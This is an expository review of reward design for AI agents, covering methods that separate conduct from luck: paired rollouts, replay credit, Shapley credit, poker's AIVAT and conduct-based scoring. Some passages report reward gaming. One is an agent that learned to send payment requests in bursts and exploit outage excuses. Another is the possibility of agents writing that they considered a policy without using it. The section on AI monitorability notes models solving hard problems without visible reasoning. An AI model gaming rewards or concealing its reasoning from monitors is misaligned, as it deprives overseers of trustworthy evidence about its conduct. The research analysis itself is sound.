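Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use no list of qualities. They divide the reward model's internal representation of a reply into two parts and calculate the reward from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes this possible. The resulting reward model was less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But the method selects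 what counts toward the reward by how well it predicts people's preferences. If nearly all annotators like flattery, flattery predicts their choices, and the method has no independent basis for excluding it.

Annotators can supply some of the missing information by giving reasons. In an example from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), someone teaches a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model could learn to prefer red. If the person explains that size matters, the paper's method trains the reward model to base the preference on features related to that explanation. In simulated robot tasks, the method achieved up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions such as the colours changed.

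This assumes that people know their own reasons. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the four students who said they had ignored the results had in fact been influenced by them. A reviewer might sincerely write that she marked down the kettle conversation for its tone, even though she would have approved of the same tone if the refund had gone through.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that existing work on robust reward models deals mainly with features of the reply, such as length and formatting. These features are part of the agent's conduct, not its circumstances. A reward model that ignores length could still give the refund agent a low score because of an outage or an impatient customer. To correct for such circumstances, the training data would have to record them or vary them independently of the agent's replies.

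Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preferences in experiments that randomly assign prompts and replies to a representative group of people. A shop could do this with paid reviewers but not with ordinary star ratings, because each customer rates a conversation that she started herself.

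## Comparing attempts made under the same conditions

A shop cannot control which customers write to it, but it can choose which of the agent's attempts to compare. If two attempts were made during the same outage, the outage cannot explain why one received a higher reward. Employers do the same when they judge staff against colleagues who worked under the same conditions. Economists call this relative performance evaluation, and their theory explains which information about circumstances is worth using.

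### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a contract between an employer and a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. The employer sees a result x, which depends on both effort and chance, and may also see some further signal y. Holmstrom proved that using y in the contract can make both sides better off if and only if y is informative about effort once x is known. The signal is uninformative when the probability of x and y under effort a splits into two factors,

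P(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because y then changes nothing about what x reveals. Any other signal has some value, however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

A signal can be informative even if the worker has no influence over it. In the refund example, learning that the payment tool was faulty makes a successful refund stronger evidence of care and a failed refund weaker evidence of carelessness. The chance that the agent was careful is 33% after a failure with a working tool and 40% after a failure with a faulty one.

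Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks. Some breakdowns start in a component he does not maintain. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays him more for a given running time when the fault lay outside his control. His pay still rises with running time in those cases, because a machine that ran a long time before the other component failed was probably well maintained.

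The reason to adjust for luck is different for AI agents than for workers. Workers dislike risk, so pay that depends on luck is less attractive to them and doesn't make them work harder. Risk aversion isn't a concern with a training algorithm, but luck unrelated to the agent's actions still slows training, which is its only effect.

When a shock affects several workers, each worker's results provide information about it. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) concluded that competition between workers is useful only for the information it provides. He also showed that if a shared shock adds to everyone's output, the average output can contain all the available information about the shock. Pay then needs to depend only on the worker's own output and that average. Group-relative training uses the same two quantities when it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward.

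### Whether executives are paid for luck

Companies do not always follow this advice. In 2001, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the pay of oil company chief executives rose as much when oil prices raised the company's value as when its value rose for other reasons. Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, examined 78 US oil and gas companies over 24 years and found that a 10% rise in oil prices was associated with a 2% rise in executive pay. The link was stronger at companies with more insiders on the board, which suggests that some executives influence their own pay.

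Executive pay may rise with oil prices for other reasons. Davis and Hausman note that companies may need more effort from executives when oil is expensive and pay them more to get it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show that an informative signal can be worthless if the contract cannot respond to it, for example because pay has a lower limit. Group-relative training has no such limit, since an attempt's reward minus the group average can be negative.

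Researchers also disagree about whether executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad luck. Davis and Hausman found this asymmetry in the oil industry. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested for it across industries with more than 200 versions of the analysis and found no asymmetry. They reproduced the asymmetry reported in earlier work, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014 and after small changes to the method. Pay can still rise with good luck as much as it falls with bad luck, so their result doesn't show that companies remove luck from pay.

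Part of the difficulty is separating luck from skill. Daniel and colleagues count at least 17 decisions that a researcher has to make to do this, including which companies to treat as peers. Group-relative training avoids having to choose peers, because it compares attempts by the same agent at the same task.

### What the group average leaves in

For two attempts at one task, the difference in reward is

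R₁ − R₂ = (conduct₁ − conduct₂) + (circumstances₁ − circumstances₂) + other differences

Comparing the rewards of attempts at the same task cancels out the task's difficulty, which is the same for every attempt. It does not remove the effect of an outage or grading mistake that affects only one attempt, because the other attempts' rewards contain no information about that event.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies paired rollouts, in which all attempts in a group share one schedule of random events. This is done in a simulator, where the developer controls the random numbers that decide which tool calls fail. Ordinarily, each attempt gets its own numbers. In paired rollouts, the agent still samples its actions separately in each attempt. Each group gets a new schedule, so the mix of faults that any single attempt can face is the same as in ordinary rollouts.

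The attempts may call tools in different orders, so numbering the calls in sequence would not keep the schedules aligned. Sakib instead labels each random draw with the tool, the item it acts on, and how many times the agent has made that request. The second try at refunding a particular order then gets the same draw in every attempt, even if one agent searched for the customer first. Rewording a request does not produce a new draw.

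### The luck share

To measure how much the schedule matters, Sakib splits the variance of the reward for one task and one policy into two parts. The part between schedules is the variance of the average reward from one schedule to another. The part within schedules is whatever variance remains when the schedule is fixed. The luck share is

λ = variance between schedules / (variance between schedules + variance within schedules)

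In the refund agent's table, completion averages 0.85 with a working payment tool and 0.25 with a faulty one, and each condition occurs half the time. If the schedule determines only whether the tool works, the variance between schedules is 0.3² = 0.09. Overall, 55% of refunds succeed, so the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The luck share is 0.09 / 0.2475, or 36%.

When two attempts have separate schedules, the difference between their results has twice the total variance, or 0.495. When they share a schedule, the variation between schedules cancels and the variance is 2 × 0.1575 = 0.315. A developer using separate schedules would need 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.6, times as many comparisons as one using shared schedules to be equally certain.

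The remaining 64% includes skill, any randomness that the schedule doesn't cover, and the interaction between care and the tool's condition. Paired rollouts keep that interaction in the comparison, so the agent can still learn the value of care when every attempt in a group has a faulty tool.

Sharing a schedule does not bias the gradient if the baseline is the average reward of the other attempts, because the agent samples its actions without knowing the schedule. If the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, shared and separate schedules can produce slightly different average updates.

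### One wrong grade among eight correct attempts

Grading errors show most clearly what a shared schedule can prevent. Suppose that all eight attempts in a group are correct, but the grader wrongly rejects one of them. The rewards are seven 1s and a 0, with an average of 0.875. Sakib uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by seven instead of eight and comes to 0.354. The adjusted rewards are

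rejected attempt: (0 − 0.875) / 0.354 = −2.47

each other attempt: (1 − 0.875) / 0.354 = +0.35

The algorithm makes the rejected attempt much less likely and the others slightly more likely, although all eight were equally correct.

If the grader rejects 10% of correct attempts at random, 57% of all-correct groups contain such a false difference. At a 5% error rate the figure is 34%, and at 2% it is 15%. With a shared schedule, the grader rejects either all eight attempts or none. Every adjusted reward is then 0, so the group has no effect on the agent.

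### When a shared schedule adds noise

Removing luck from the rewards does not always remove noise from the gradient, as Sakib proves with a small counterexample. An agent with a single parameter chooses between a procedure that always works and one that never does, and at first picks each half the time. The grader misses 10% of successes. When all eight attempts in a group share the grader's errors, the variance of reward differences falls from 0.495 to 0.450, but the variance of the gradient estimate rises from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

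Every group with mixed results already points the gradient in the right direction, so losing successes to grading errors makes the gradient noisier. If each attempt has its own grading error, losing one success slightly weakens the group's estimate, but if all the attempts in a group share an error, one group in ten loses all its successes and contributes nothing to the gradient.

For this kind of grading error, sharing reduces the variance of the gradient exactly when

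E|g|² < (1/G²) × E[sum of |Dᵢ − D̄|² over the truly successful attempts]

Here g is the gradient estimate the group would give with correct grades, G is the number of attempts, Dᵢ is the direction term for attempt i, and D̄ is the group's average direction term. The left side reflects the harm from losing a whole group, and the right side reflects the harm from losing successes separately. If all eight attempts are correct, g is 0 and sharing cannot do worse.

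With only one parameter, every successful attempt pushes the agent the same way. A language model has so many parameters that its successful attempts can push in quite different directions, which makes the right side larger. In the model Sakib measured, the left side was only 19% to 27% of the right side.

### The paired-rollout experiment

Sakib then tested whether paired rollouts help an agent learn. The agent was a two-billion-parameter model in a simulated back office, where it used 13 tools to change addresses, cancel orders, issue refunds and arrange shipments. A program graded each attempt by comparing the final records with the correct ones. In one condition, each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary failure, an outage or out-of-date information. About three quarters of attempts had at least one fault. In the other condition, the tools worked but the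 grader rejected 10% of correct results.

In each condition, three training runs used shared schedules and three used separate ones. Matching runs used the same tasks in the same order. Each run had 100 updates, with eight attempts at each of 24 tasks per update. Sakib registered the analysis in advance, when only one pilot run was complete, and disclosed that run in the registration.

The main measure was the true success rate averaged over six tests from the start to the end of training. To count as a success, shared schedules had to raise this average by at least 3 percentage points and improve it in all three pairs of runs. Neither condition met the standard.

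| | Tool faults | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain during training | +3.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 95% interval | −0.4 to +7.8 | −2.9 to +3.3 |
| Gain in each pair of runs | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Final success, shared schedules | 66.8% | 89.4% |
| Final success, separate schedules | 61.8% | 88.0% |

Under tool faults, the average gain was large enough, but one pair of runs showed a tiny loss. With shared schedules, final success improved in all three pairs, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points, an average of 5.1 points before rounding. This is encouraging, but final success was not the main test, and three pairs are too few to show much about how training runs vary.

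The result under wrong grades is harder to interpret. Two runs trained with correct grades reached 89.9%, so the grading errors may have done too little damage for shared schedules to repair much. Sakib warns against treating that comparison as a limit on the possible benefit, partly because the runs used different equipment. Repeating one run on another type of processor changed its average success during training by 5 points, more than the average gain in either condition.

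Two further tests involved new difficulties. In the first, the initial attempt at every change to the records failed. Agents trained with shared schedules did 5.4 points better on average across three stages of training, which met the registered standard, although the 95% interval ran from −1.0 to +12.2. In the second, which used two kinds of fault absent from training, they did 2.3 points better, enough to rule out the 3-point loss that Sakib had set as the limit.

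Sakib also tested agents with the faults switched on, which gives some evidence on a question that Wu and colleagues' study of tool failures left open. Agents trained without faults succeeded 56.4% of the time in this test, less often than either group trained with faults, so practice with faulty tools probably taught those groups something useful.

### Less noise without clearly faster learning

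Sakib measured the gradient noise directly at eight stages of training, using agents from two of the runs with tool faults. Sharing schedules reduced the total variance of the gradient estimate at every stage, by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for wrong grades. But one of those two runs belonged to the pair that showed no gain in average success, so lower variance does not guarantee faster learning.

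Lost comparisons may be part of the reason. Under tool faults, more than half the groups with shared schedules had eight identical rewards, compared with about 13% of groups with separate schedules. Some of the reward differences within the groups with separate schedules were due to luck, and removing them did no harm. Others may have reflected useful differences in conduct that a severe shared schedule hid by making every attempt fail. It is not possible to tell from the reward counts which differences were luck and which were conduct.

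Sharing schedules also reduces variety. An update with 24 groups of eight attempts contains 192 schedules if each attempt has its own, but only 24 if each group shares one. The test on new kinds of fault showed no sign of serious harm from this, although it covered only two kinds.

The luck share rose from 33–38% at the start of training to 44–53% at the end. As an agent improves, its attempts may differ less in quality, so more of the remaining variation comes from the schedule. Shared schedules might then matter most late in training, but the experiment was too small to test this.

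### Replaying an episode with one changed decision

Paired rollouts compare whole attempts, so every step in an attempt still gets the same score. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents TWICE, a method for estimating the effect of a single decision. TWICE goes back to one turn of a finished episode, makes the agent choose again, and lets it continue to the end with the same random numbers as before. The difference between the two results is the credit for the original decision. Earlier methods also replayed episodes from a chosen turn, but with fresh random numbers.

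The researchers tested the method mainly on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search tool and the grader always give the same output for the same input, so the only randomness comes from the agent, which samples each token it writes. TWICE therefore removes a different kind of luck than paired rollouts do, since paired rollouts share the environment's random events but leave the agent's sampling separate. A follow-up search that the agent happens to choose at turn 3 is part of its conduct, but it is luck for the purpose of judging the agent's decision at turn 2.

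To repeat this luck, TWICE samples by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total. If "search" scores 2.0 and "answer" scores 1.5, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the agent answers. In the replay, the earlier change might raise the score for "search" to 2.2. With the same random numbers, the totals are 2.3 and 2.4, and the agent still answers. Fresh random numbers could easily have reversed the choice and made an unimportant change look decisive.

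The random numbers have to stay aligned even when the two versions differ in length. TWICE labels them by turn, line and position within the line, so a longer search query at turn 2 doesn't shift the numbers used at turn 3. Replacing these labels with a single sequence for the whole episode lowered the correlation between the paired results from 0.57 to 0.29.

That correlation, ρ, determines the benefit:

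variance with shared randomness = (1 − ρ) × variance with fresh randomness

A correlation of 0.57 between paired results leaves 43% of the variance in their difference. Shared randomness helps most with small effects, because a change that hardly matters usually leads to the same result in both versions and gets a credit of exactly 0. If an effect is half as large, a developer using fresh randomness needs about four times as many comparisons to tell whether it is good or bad, while about twice as many are enough with shared randomness if few comparisons favor the worse version.

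### Results of twin-world credit

Surio and colleagues trained models with three and seven billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of questions. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model | Tokens per update compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
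| Replay with fresh randomness | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

The researchers also checked the credit assigned to 1,036 decisions against estimates from 128 further rollouts per decision. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, GRPO rewarded a bad decision or penalised a good one 31.8% of the time. Replay with fresh randomness did so 21.7% of the time, and TWICE did so 6.9% of the time.

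Shared randomness accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. TWICE also chooses which turns to replay, favouring those where a different choice seems likely to change the result and replaying takes little compute. When the researchers kept this selection but used fresh random numbers, the three-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%. So 3.8 of the 5.3 points gained over GRPO came without shared randomness, and sharing it added the other 1.5.

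The method needs tools that the developer can replay, such as a fixed document collection, isolated program code or a simulator. Live web searches need stored copies of the results. In one test, the researchers made the search tool unreliable by giving each retrieved passage a 30% chance of being replaced. The correlation fell to 0.36, but TWICE still scored 1.7 points more than replay with fresh randomness. Imperfect replay makes the credit noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as each version remains a fair sample of what the agent would do.

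Replay can also fail in less obvious ways. Zhang distinguishes between feeding the same text back into a model, restoring the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment outside it. Developers who only feed back the text may get a different continuation for reasons unrelated to the changed decision. Repeating a branch without changing anything shows how much noise the replay adds.

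The paper is by five researchers at the University of Sheffield, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Michigan, and nobody else appears to have published a replication. Their tests cover question answering and two simulated text environments, with at most eight searches per episode, so the benefit for agents that take dozens of steps is unknown. The two versions of a long episode have more opportunities to diverge, which lowers the correlation.

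### Predicting what else would have happened

A shop cannot rerun a conversation with a real customer, but it might train a model to predict how the conversation would have changed if the agent had acted differently. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Look Back*, using what they call counterfactual world models. An ordinary world model predicts the future from the present state and an action. A counterfactual world model also receives the record of what really happened, so it only has to predict what a different action would have changed. For example, if the record shows that a customer was already angry about a late delivery, the model does not have to predict whether she would be.

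The researchers build these models in two ways. If a simulator can produce pairs of episodes with the same random events, they train the model on those pairs. Otherwise, they train an ordinary world model, infer the random input that would have produced a recorded event, and rerun the model with that input and a different action. They then use the predicted results as the baseline for the real one.

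Kim and colleagues prove that the counterfactual model can be easier to learn when the environment is more complicated than the effects of the agent's actions. In their experiments in such environments, the model also led to better policies. But credit now depends on the model's predictions. If it wrongly predicts that an honest message would have calmed the customer, the agent is blamed for something its honesty could not have changed.

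### Dividing credit between several decisions

Changing one decision at a time can mislead when decisions depend on each other. If a refund needs both a correct order number and a correct amount, changing either one makes the refund fail, so each seems to deserve all the credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. For each decision, the method measures how much replacing it changes the result under every combination of the other decisions, then takes a weighted average of those changes.

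The main test separates skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides it regardless of the last action.

Suppose the agent picks each action at random, goes to the skill branch, chooses the right last action and earns a reward of 1. Replacing an action means redrawing it at random while keeping the rest of the episode unchanged where possible.

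| Actions replaced | Average reward | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0 |
| First only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Replacing the first action lowers the reward by 0.25 if the last action is kept and by nothing if the last action has already been replaced, so the first action's credit is the average, 0.125. Replacing the last action lowers the reward by 0.50 if the first is kept and by 0.25 if the first has already been replaced, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.50, which is how much better the episode went than a random one. On the luck branch, replacing the last action never changes the reward, so that action gets no credit.

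Li and colleagues trained agents on a 100-step version, running each method 50 times. Without extra noise in the rewards, several older methods did as well as theirs or slightly better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3, three times the largest reward for skill, their method succeeded more often than all the others. This is what one would expect if the method's advantage comes from cancelling luck.

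In a second test, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting smaller immediate rewards. Every run started with one example of a perfect attempt. The method was the only one that still worked beyond 10 steps, but it failed unless it also replayed the most informative parts of earlier attempts. It used 16 simulated alternatives for each real attempt, so it needed fewer real attempts than the other methods but not less simulation overall.

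Both environments are small enough to list every state in a table, and neither involves a language model. The credit each decision receives also depends on the alternative it is compared with. The researchers analysed an agent that had to fetch a key and open a door. When they compared it with a random agent, almost every step received credit. The credit shifted to the key, the door and the steps leading to them when the comparison was with an agent that could already navigate. A developer has to decide which comparison best reflects the conduct the reward should encourage.

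### Selecting luck by mistake

Replaying an episode several times can also make an agent look better than it is. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) tested game-playing agents that could no longer learn. At intervals they copied the game, let the agent continue in seven copies, and kept the copy with the best prospects. In their main test, on the survival game Craftax, this raised the total reward by 12.8%.

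Most of that gain came from selecting the luckiest copies. With the stronger agent, all seven copies began with the same action at 84.9% of these points, so the procedure usually chose between different consequences of the same decision. When the copies shared the game's random events, the differences between them shrank substantially. Admoni and colleagues recommend that evaluators report whether a gain comes from better actions or better luck. The same check would help developers who train an agent on the best of several attempts, since the best attempt may only have been luckier than the others.

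### Luck-adjusted scoring in poker

Poker researchers had a practical way to remove luck from scores several years before these experiments. Chance affects poker so strongly that matches between programs and professionals could last for days without a statistically clear winner. In 2018, Neil Burch and colleagues published AIVAT, a scoring method that subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand. It doesn't require replaying hands, because the probabilities of the cards are known.

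After each chance event, the method estimates how good the player's position has become, compares this with the average over all the events that could have happened, and subtracts the difference. Suppose a player has an 80% chance of winning a pot of 100 chips. A rough estimate values the position at 60 after a lucky card and 10 after an unlucky one, so the average is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50. The adjusted scores are

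lucky card: 100 − (60 − 50) = 90

unlucky card: 0 − (10 − 50) = 40

The average is still 80 chips, the correct value, even though the estimates of 60 and 10 were poor. The standard deviation falls from 40 to 20, and better estimates would reduce it further. The correction always averages to zero, however poor the estimates are, so it cannot bias the score.

AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the choices of any player whose strategy is known, such as a program that bets or folds with set probabilities. In two-player no-limit poker, it can reduce the number of hands needed for a clear conclusion by more than a factor of ten. The method is for evaluating players, not training them.

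A shop could adjust the refund agent's completion score for outages in this way, but it would have to estimate how often they occur. Suppose it values an attempt at 0.85 with a working payment tool and 0.25 with a faulty one, and assumes that the tool is faulty in 5% of attempts when the true figure is 10%. The correction then adds 0.03 to the agent's average score. This error does not affect a comparison between two agents if both face the same outage rate and the shop uses the same estimates for both. The comparison fails if one of them causes outages, like the agent that sent payment requests in bursts.

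## Scoring conduct directly, and deciding what the agent controls

Removing luck from a result takes a simulator, a replay or known probabilities. A shop with none of these can score what the agent did instead. Suppose it scores each refund conversation by giving the agent one point for looking up the order, one for checking the refund policy, and one for telling the customer the truth about the money. The payment outage doesn't affect these scores. The kettle conversation gets 3 points and the coat conversation gets 1, which reverses the order of their original rewards.

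### Behaviour scales and work samples

Psychologists have worked on measures of this kind since the 1960s. A behaviourally anchored rating scale attaches a description of observable behaviour to each number. On the shop's scale, a 2 might mean "sends whatever amount the customer asks for" and a 4 "checks the order and the refund period before paying". The rater picks the description that fits instead of forming a general opinion.

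Behaviour-based scales brought little improvement. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) records a debate in which the side opposed to ratings reviewed this history. Landy and Farr, two psychologists who had published many articles on these scales, thought the gains so small that in 1980 they called for a moratorium on further research on rating scales. Later reviews suggested that users liked the scales, but found little evidence that ratings became more reliable or valid. Training raters to apply a common standard made them agree slightly more.

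The same speakers attribute much of the failure to motive. Supervisors may be able to rate accurately but prefer to keep the peace with their staff or make their own team look good. A paid reviewer of AI conversations has no such relationship with the agent, so the evidence from employee ratings may understate how accurately reviewers would rate an agent.

Work samples remove more contamination because trained observers score everyone on the same tasks, performed with the same equipment. Cucina and Hayes, in *E Pluribus Unum?*, cite a description of hands-on tests as the "gold standard" for measuring job performance. They also report that mental ability appears to affect supervisors' ratings only through job knowledge and performance on tasks like these, which suggests that work samples measure the work more directly than ratings do.

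Both methods tend to reduce contamination but increase deficiency. A work sample shows what someone can do for an afternoon under observation, but not whether they take the same care on an ordinary day. A checklist omits whatever its designers did not think of. The shop's three checks give an agent no extra credit for spotting a forged receipt, and no penalty for looking up the order and ignoring what it finds. Results reflect more of the agent's conduct here, since money sent to a fraudster eventually shows up in the accounts, whichever step let it through.

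Behaviour scales also work poorly with corrections for reviewer severity. Cucina and Hayes warn that adjusting the scores may break their link to the behaviour descriptions. If the shop raises a strict reviewer's score from 2 to 3.1, the new score no longer corresponds to anything the agent did.

### Errors inside rewarded attempts

A reward for the final result reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how many such mistakes remained when they trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. With ordinary GRPO, the share of failed tool calls in correctly answered attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

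The Microsoft researchers addressed errors by changing which attempts the model learned from. They decided against deducting points because they expected penalties to discourage exploration early in training and to invite gaming. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem. The algorithm keeps a random half of the failures and half of the successes, favouring successes with few tool errors and tidy formatting. If 20 attempts succeed, 10 successes and 6 failures remain, so the success rate is still 62.5% and the baseline does not change.

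Tool errors in successful attempts then kept falling. The new method stayed more accurate than ordinary GRPO on two mathematics contests, and its answers became shorter. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it selected from 32 attempts per problem while ordinary GRPO made only 16.

The selection rule still contains a judgment about good conduct. It treats an attempt without any tool calls as if half its calls had failed, to encourage tool use, though some problems may not need tools. Shang and colleagues tried another such rule, which used a detector for recurring phrases to disfavour successful attempts that repeated themselves, and the model's scores fell. The detector had flagged attempts in which the model ran similar code with different inputs to check its answer.

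### Rewriting the record

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) avoids the extra attempts by editing existing ones. When the model writes code that fails, it gets up to three chances to correct it. If a correction works, the working code replaces the failed code in the training record. If the two versions are less than 50% similar, the new reasoning also replaces the old. The model then learns from a history in which it wrote working code on the first try.

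| Test of a four-billion-parameter model | Ordinary training | Trained on edited records, editing on during the test | Trained on edited records, editing off during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 56.9% | 60.2% | 59.8% |

The headline gains come from the middle column, where the editing also hid failed code from the model during the test. The last column is a better measure of what the model learned. Even that column may overstate the method's advantage on the 2025 contest, because ordinary training with a lower learning rate reached 63.3% there.

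Editing works well for errors in the model's own code, since the same code usually fails again in the same way, but it works badly for outages. If the refund agent's payment call fails and an identical second call succeeds, the edited record contains one successful call and no longer shows the retry, which is the conduct worth rewarding. Xu and colleagues recognised a version of this problem and, for a seven-billion-parameter model, left 30% of attempts unedited to preserve its ability to recover from errors.

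### Rewards for valid tool calls

A developer can also score the tool calls themselves. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, calculated the share of each attempt's calls that were valid, meaning that the tool or environment could execute them. They either added this share to the outcome reward before comparing the attempts in a group, or compared the attempts separately on success and on validity and then combined the two results. The agent can still learn from the separate comparison when every attempt in a group succeeds or every one fails.

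Each table entry gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's history taken up by failed actions and error messages.

| Task and model size | Outcome reward only | Validity added to the reward | Validity compared separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with Python, 4B | 50.4% (1.8%) | 52.5% (1.9%) | 54.7% (0.9%) |
| Mathematics with Python, 8B | 55.1% (0.8%) | 56.2% (1.0%) | 58.4% (0.6%) |
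| Questions about charts, 4B | 44.3% (3.4%) | 46.5% (2.0%) | 49.3% (1.5%) |
| Questions about charts, 8B | 49.2% (1.1%) | 49.5% (1.0%) | 52.9% (0.8%) |
| Simulated household tasks, 4B | 17.8% (23.7%) | 20.9% (36.1%) | 24.3% (10.1%) |
| Simulated household tasks, 8B | 31.2% (8.7%) | 33.6% (8.0%) | 41.2% (2.8%) |

The separate comparison had the highest accuracy and the least error text in all six settings. Simply adding validity to the reward also raised accuracy, but it increased error text in three settings, most of all for the smaller model on household tasks. When Wang and colleagues varied the weight on validity for the smaller chart model, an equal mix worked best, and too much weight on validity lowered accuracy.

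For the refund agent, the outage would contaminate this score just as it contaminated the completion score. In the kettle conversation, the order lookup and policy check worked but both payment calls failed, so validity is 2 out of 4. In the coat conversation, the only call was the payment, and it worked, so validity is 1 out of 1. The score is also deficient, because a call can be valid without being useful. Adding six pointless lookups would raise the kettle conversation's score from 2 out of 4 to 8 out of 10.

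### Reasoning that the agent does not write down

A log of tool calls shows that the agent opened the refund policy, but not whether the policy influenced its decision. To find out, a reviewer might read the reasoning that many models write before they act, but this evidence is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its researchers expected.

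One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

A reviewer who finds no mention of the refund policy in the agent's reasoning therefore can't conclude that the agent ignored it. Rewarding such mentions wouldn't help much, since an agent can learn to write that it has considered the policy without using it. The shop can get better evidence by varying the case. If the agent refunds a customer whose refund period ended yesterday as readily as one whose period ends tomorrow, it isn't applying the policy, even if its reasoning mentions it.

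### Where the agent's control ends

Scoring conduct requires deciding what the agent controls. For example, a retry after an outage is conduct, but the outage itself is a circumstance, even though both can appear within a few lines of the same conversation.

A fault can also affect the agent's later conduct. Wang and colleagues stopped household tasks partway through and inserted failed actions and error messages into the agent's history, without changing the state of the simulated house or the number of actions left. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length. The inserted errors were invalid actions, not outages, but the result suggests that a tool failure may hurt an attempt even after the tool recovers.

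The agent controls more of the outcome when it gets new options. If the shop adds a tool that queues a refund until the payment provider is working again, an agent that doesn't use it during an outage has made a mistake that the outage doesn't excuse.

Developers can test whether the agent controls an event by making it act in two different ways from the same starting points and counting how often the event occurs each way. In the earlier example, sending payment requests in bursts raised the chance of an error from 10% to 40%. With 100 attempts of each kind, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a 30-point gap would be easy to detect.

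The test measures error rates but doesn't show which errors the bursts caused, and a fair correction doesn't require that information. Each error lowers the reward by 1.0, and 10% of attempts would have had an error anyway, so a fair correction adds 0.10 to the reward for every attempt, whether or not the agent used bursts. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect training. The shop can therefore leave the error penalties unchanged, and the agent will learn on average to avoid bursts.

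### The controllability principle

Management accounting has a version of this idea, the controllability principle, under which an organization should judge managers only on what they can control. A branch manager would answer for staffing costs but not for interest rates or a rent that head office negotiated. The principle appeals to fairness, and it is also practical, because penalizing managers for something they can't change doesn't help them decide what to do differently.

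One objection is that control is usually partial. A shop manager can't prevent a flood but can keep stock off the floor and buy insurance. If the company removes all flood losses from her results, it also removes the reward for preparing. Similarly, the refund agent's care matters most when the payment tool is faulty.

Another objection comes from Holmstrom's informativeness principle, which implies that a signal can be useful even if the worker cannot influence it. For example, a reviewer needs the payment provider's records to interpret a failed refund. Conversely, the agent partly controls whether the refund goes out, but the result adds no information for a reviewer who has seen everything the agent did.

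This objection is serious if the controllability principle limits which measures an evaluator may use, because the evaluator would then have to ignore the provider's records and would make a worse judgment. It is less serious if the principle means removing the effects of uncontrollable events. The evaluator needs the provider's records to do that, so the two principles largely agree.

The principle also gives people a reason to argue that bad results were outside their control. An AI agent in training can exploit the same excuse without arguing, like the agent that learned to send payment requests in bursts.

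### When discarding an attempt excuses the agent

The simplest way to excuse a failure is to discard the attempt. Suppose a coding agent can take a light or a heavy approach to a task. The light approach succeeds 60% of the time. The heavy approach runs out of memory in 40% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of the rest, or 48% overall. If crashes count as failures, the light approach is better by 12 points. If the developer discards the crashed attempts, the heavy approach looks better by 20 points, and the agent learns to use it. In Anthropic's tests of memory limits, some models ran out of memory because they chose to install large packages.

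If a server failure instead affects 10% of attempts at random, discarding those attempts leaves the success rates at 60% and 48%, so the ranking is right and the training data contains less noise. Discarding attempts is safe only if the chance of losing one is unrelated to what the agent did and to how the attempt would have ended. Rerunning the same commands on a fresh server helps to check this, because a crash that recurs every time probably came from the commands.

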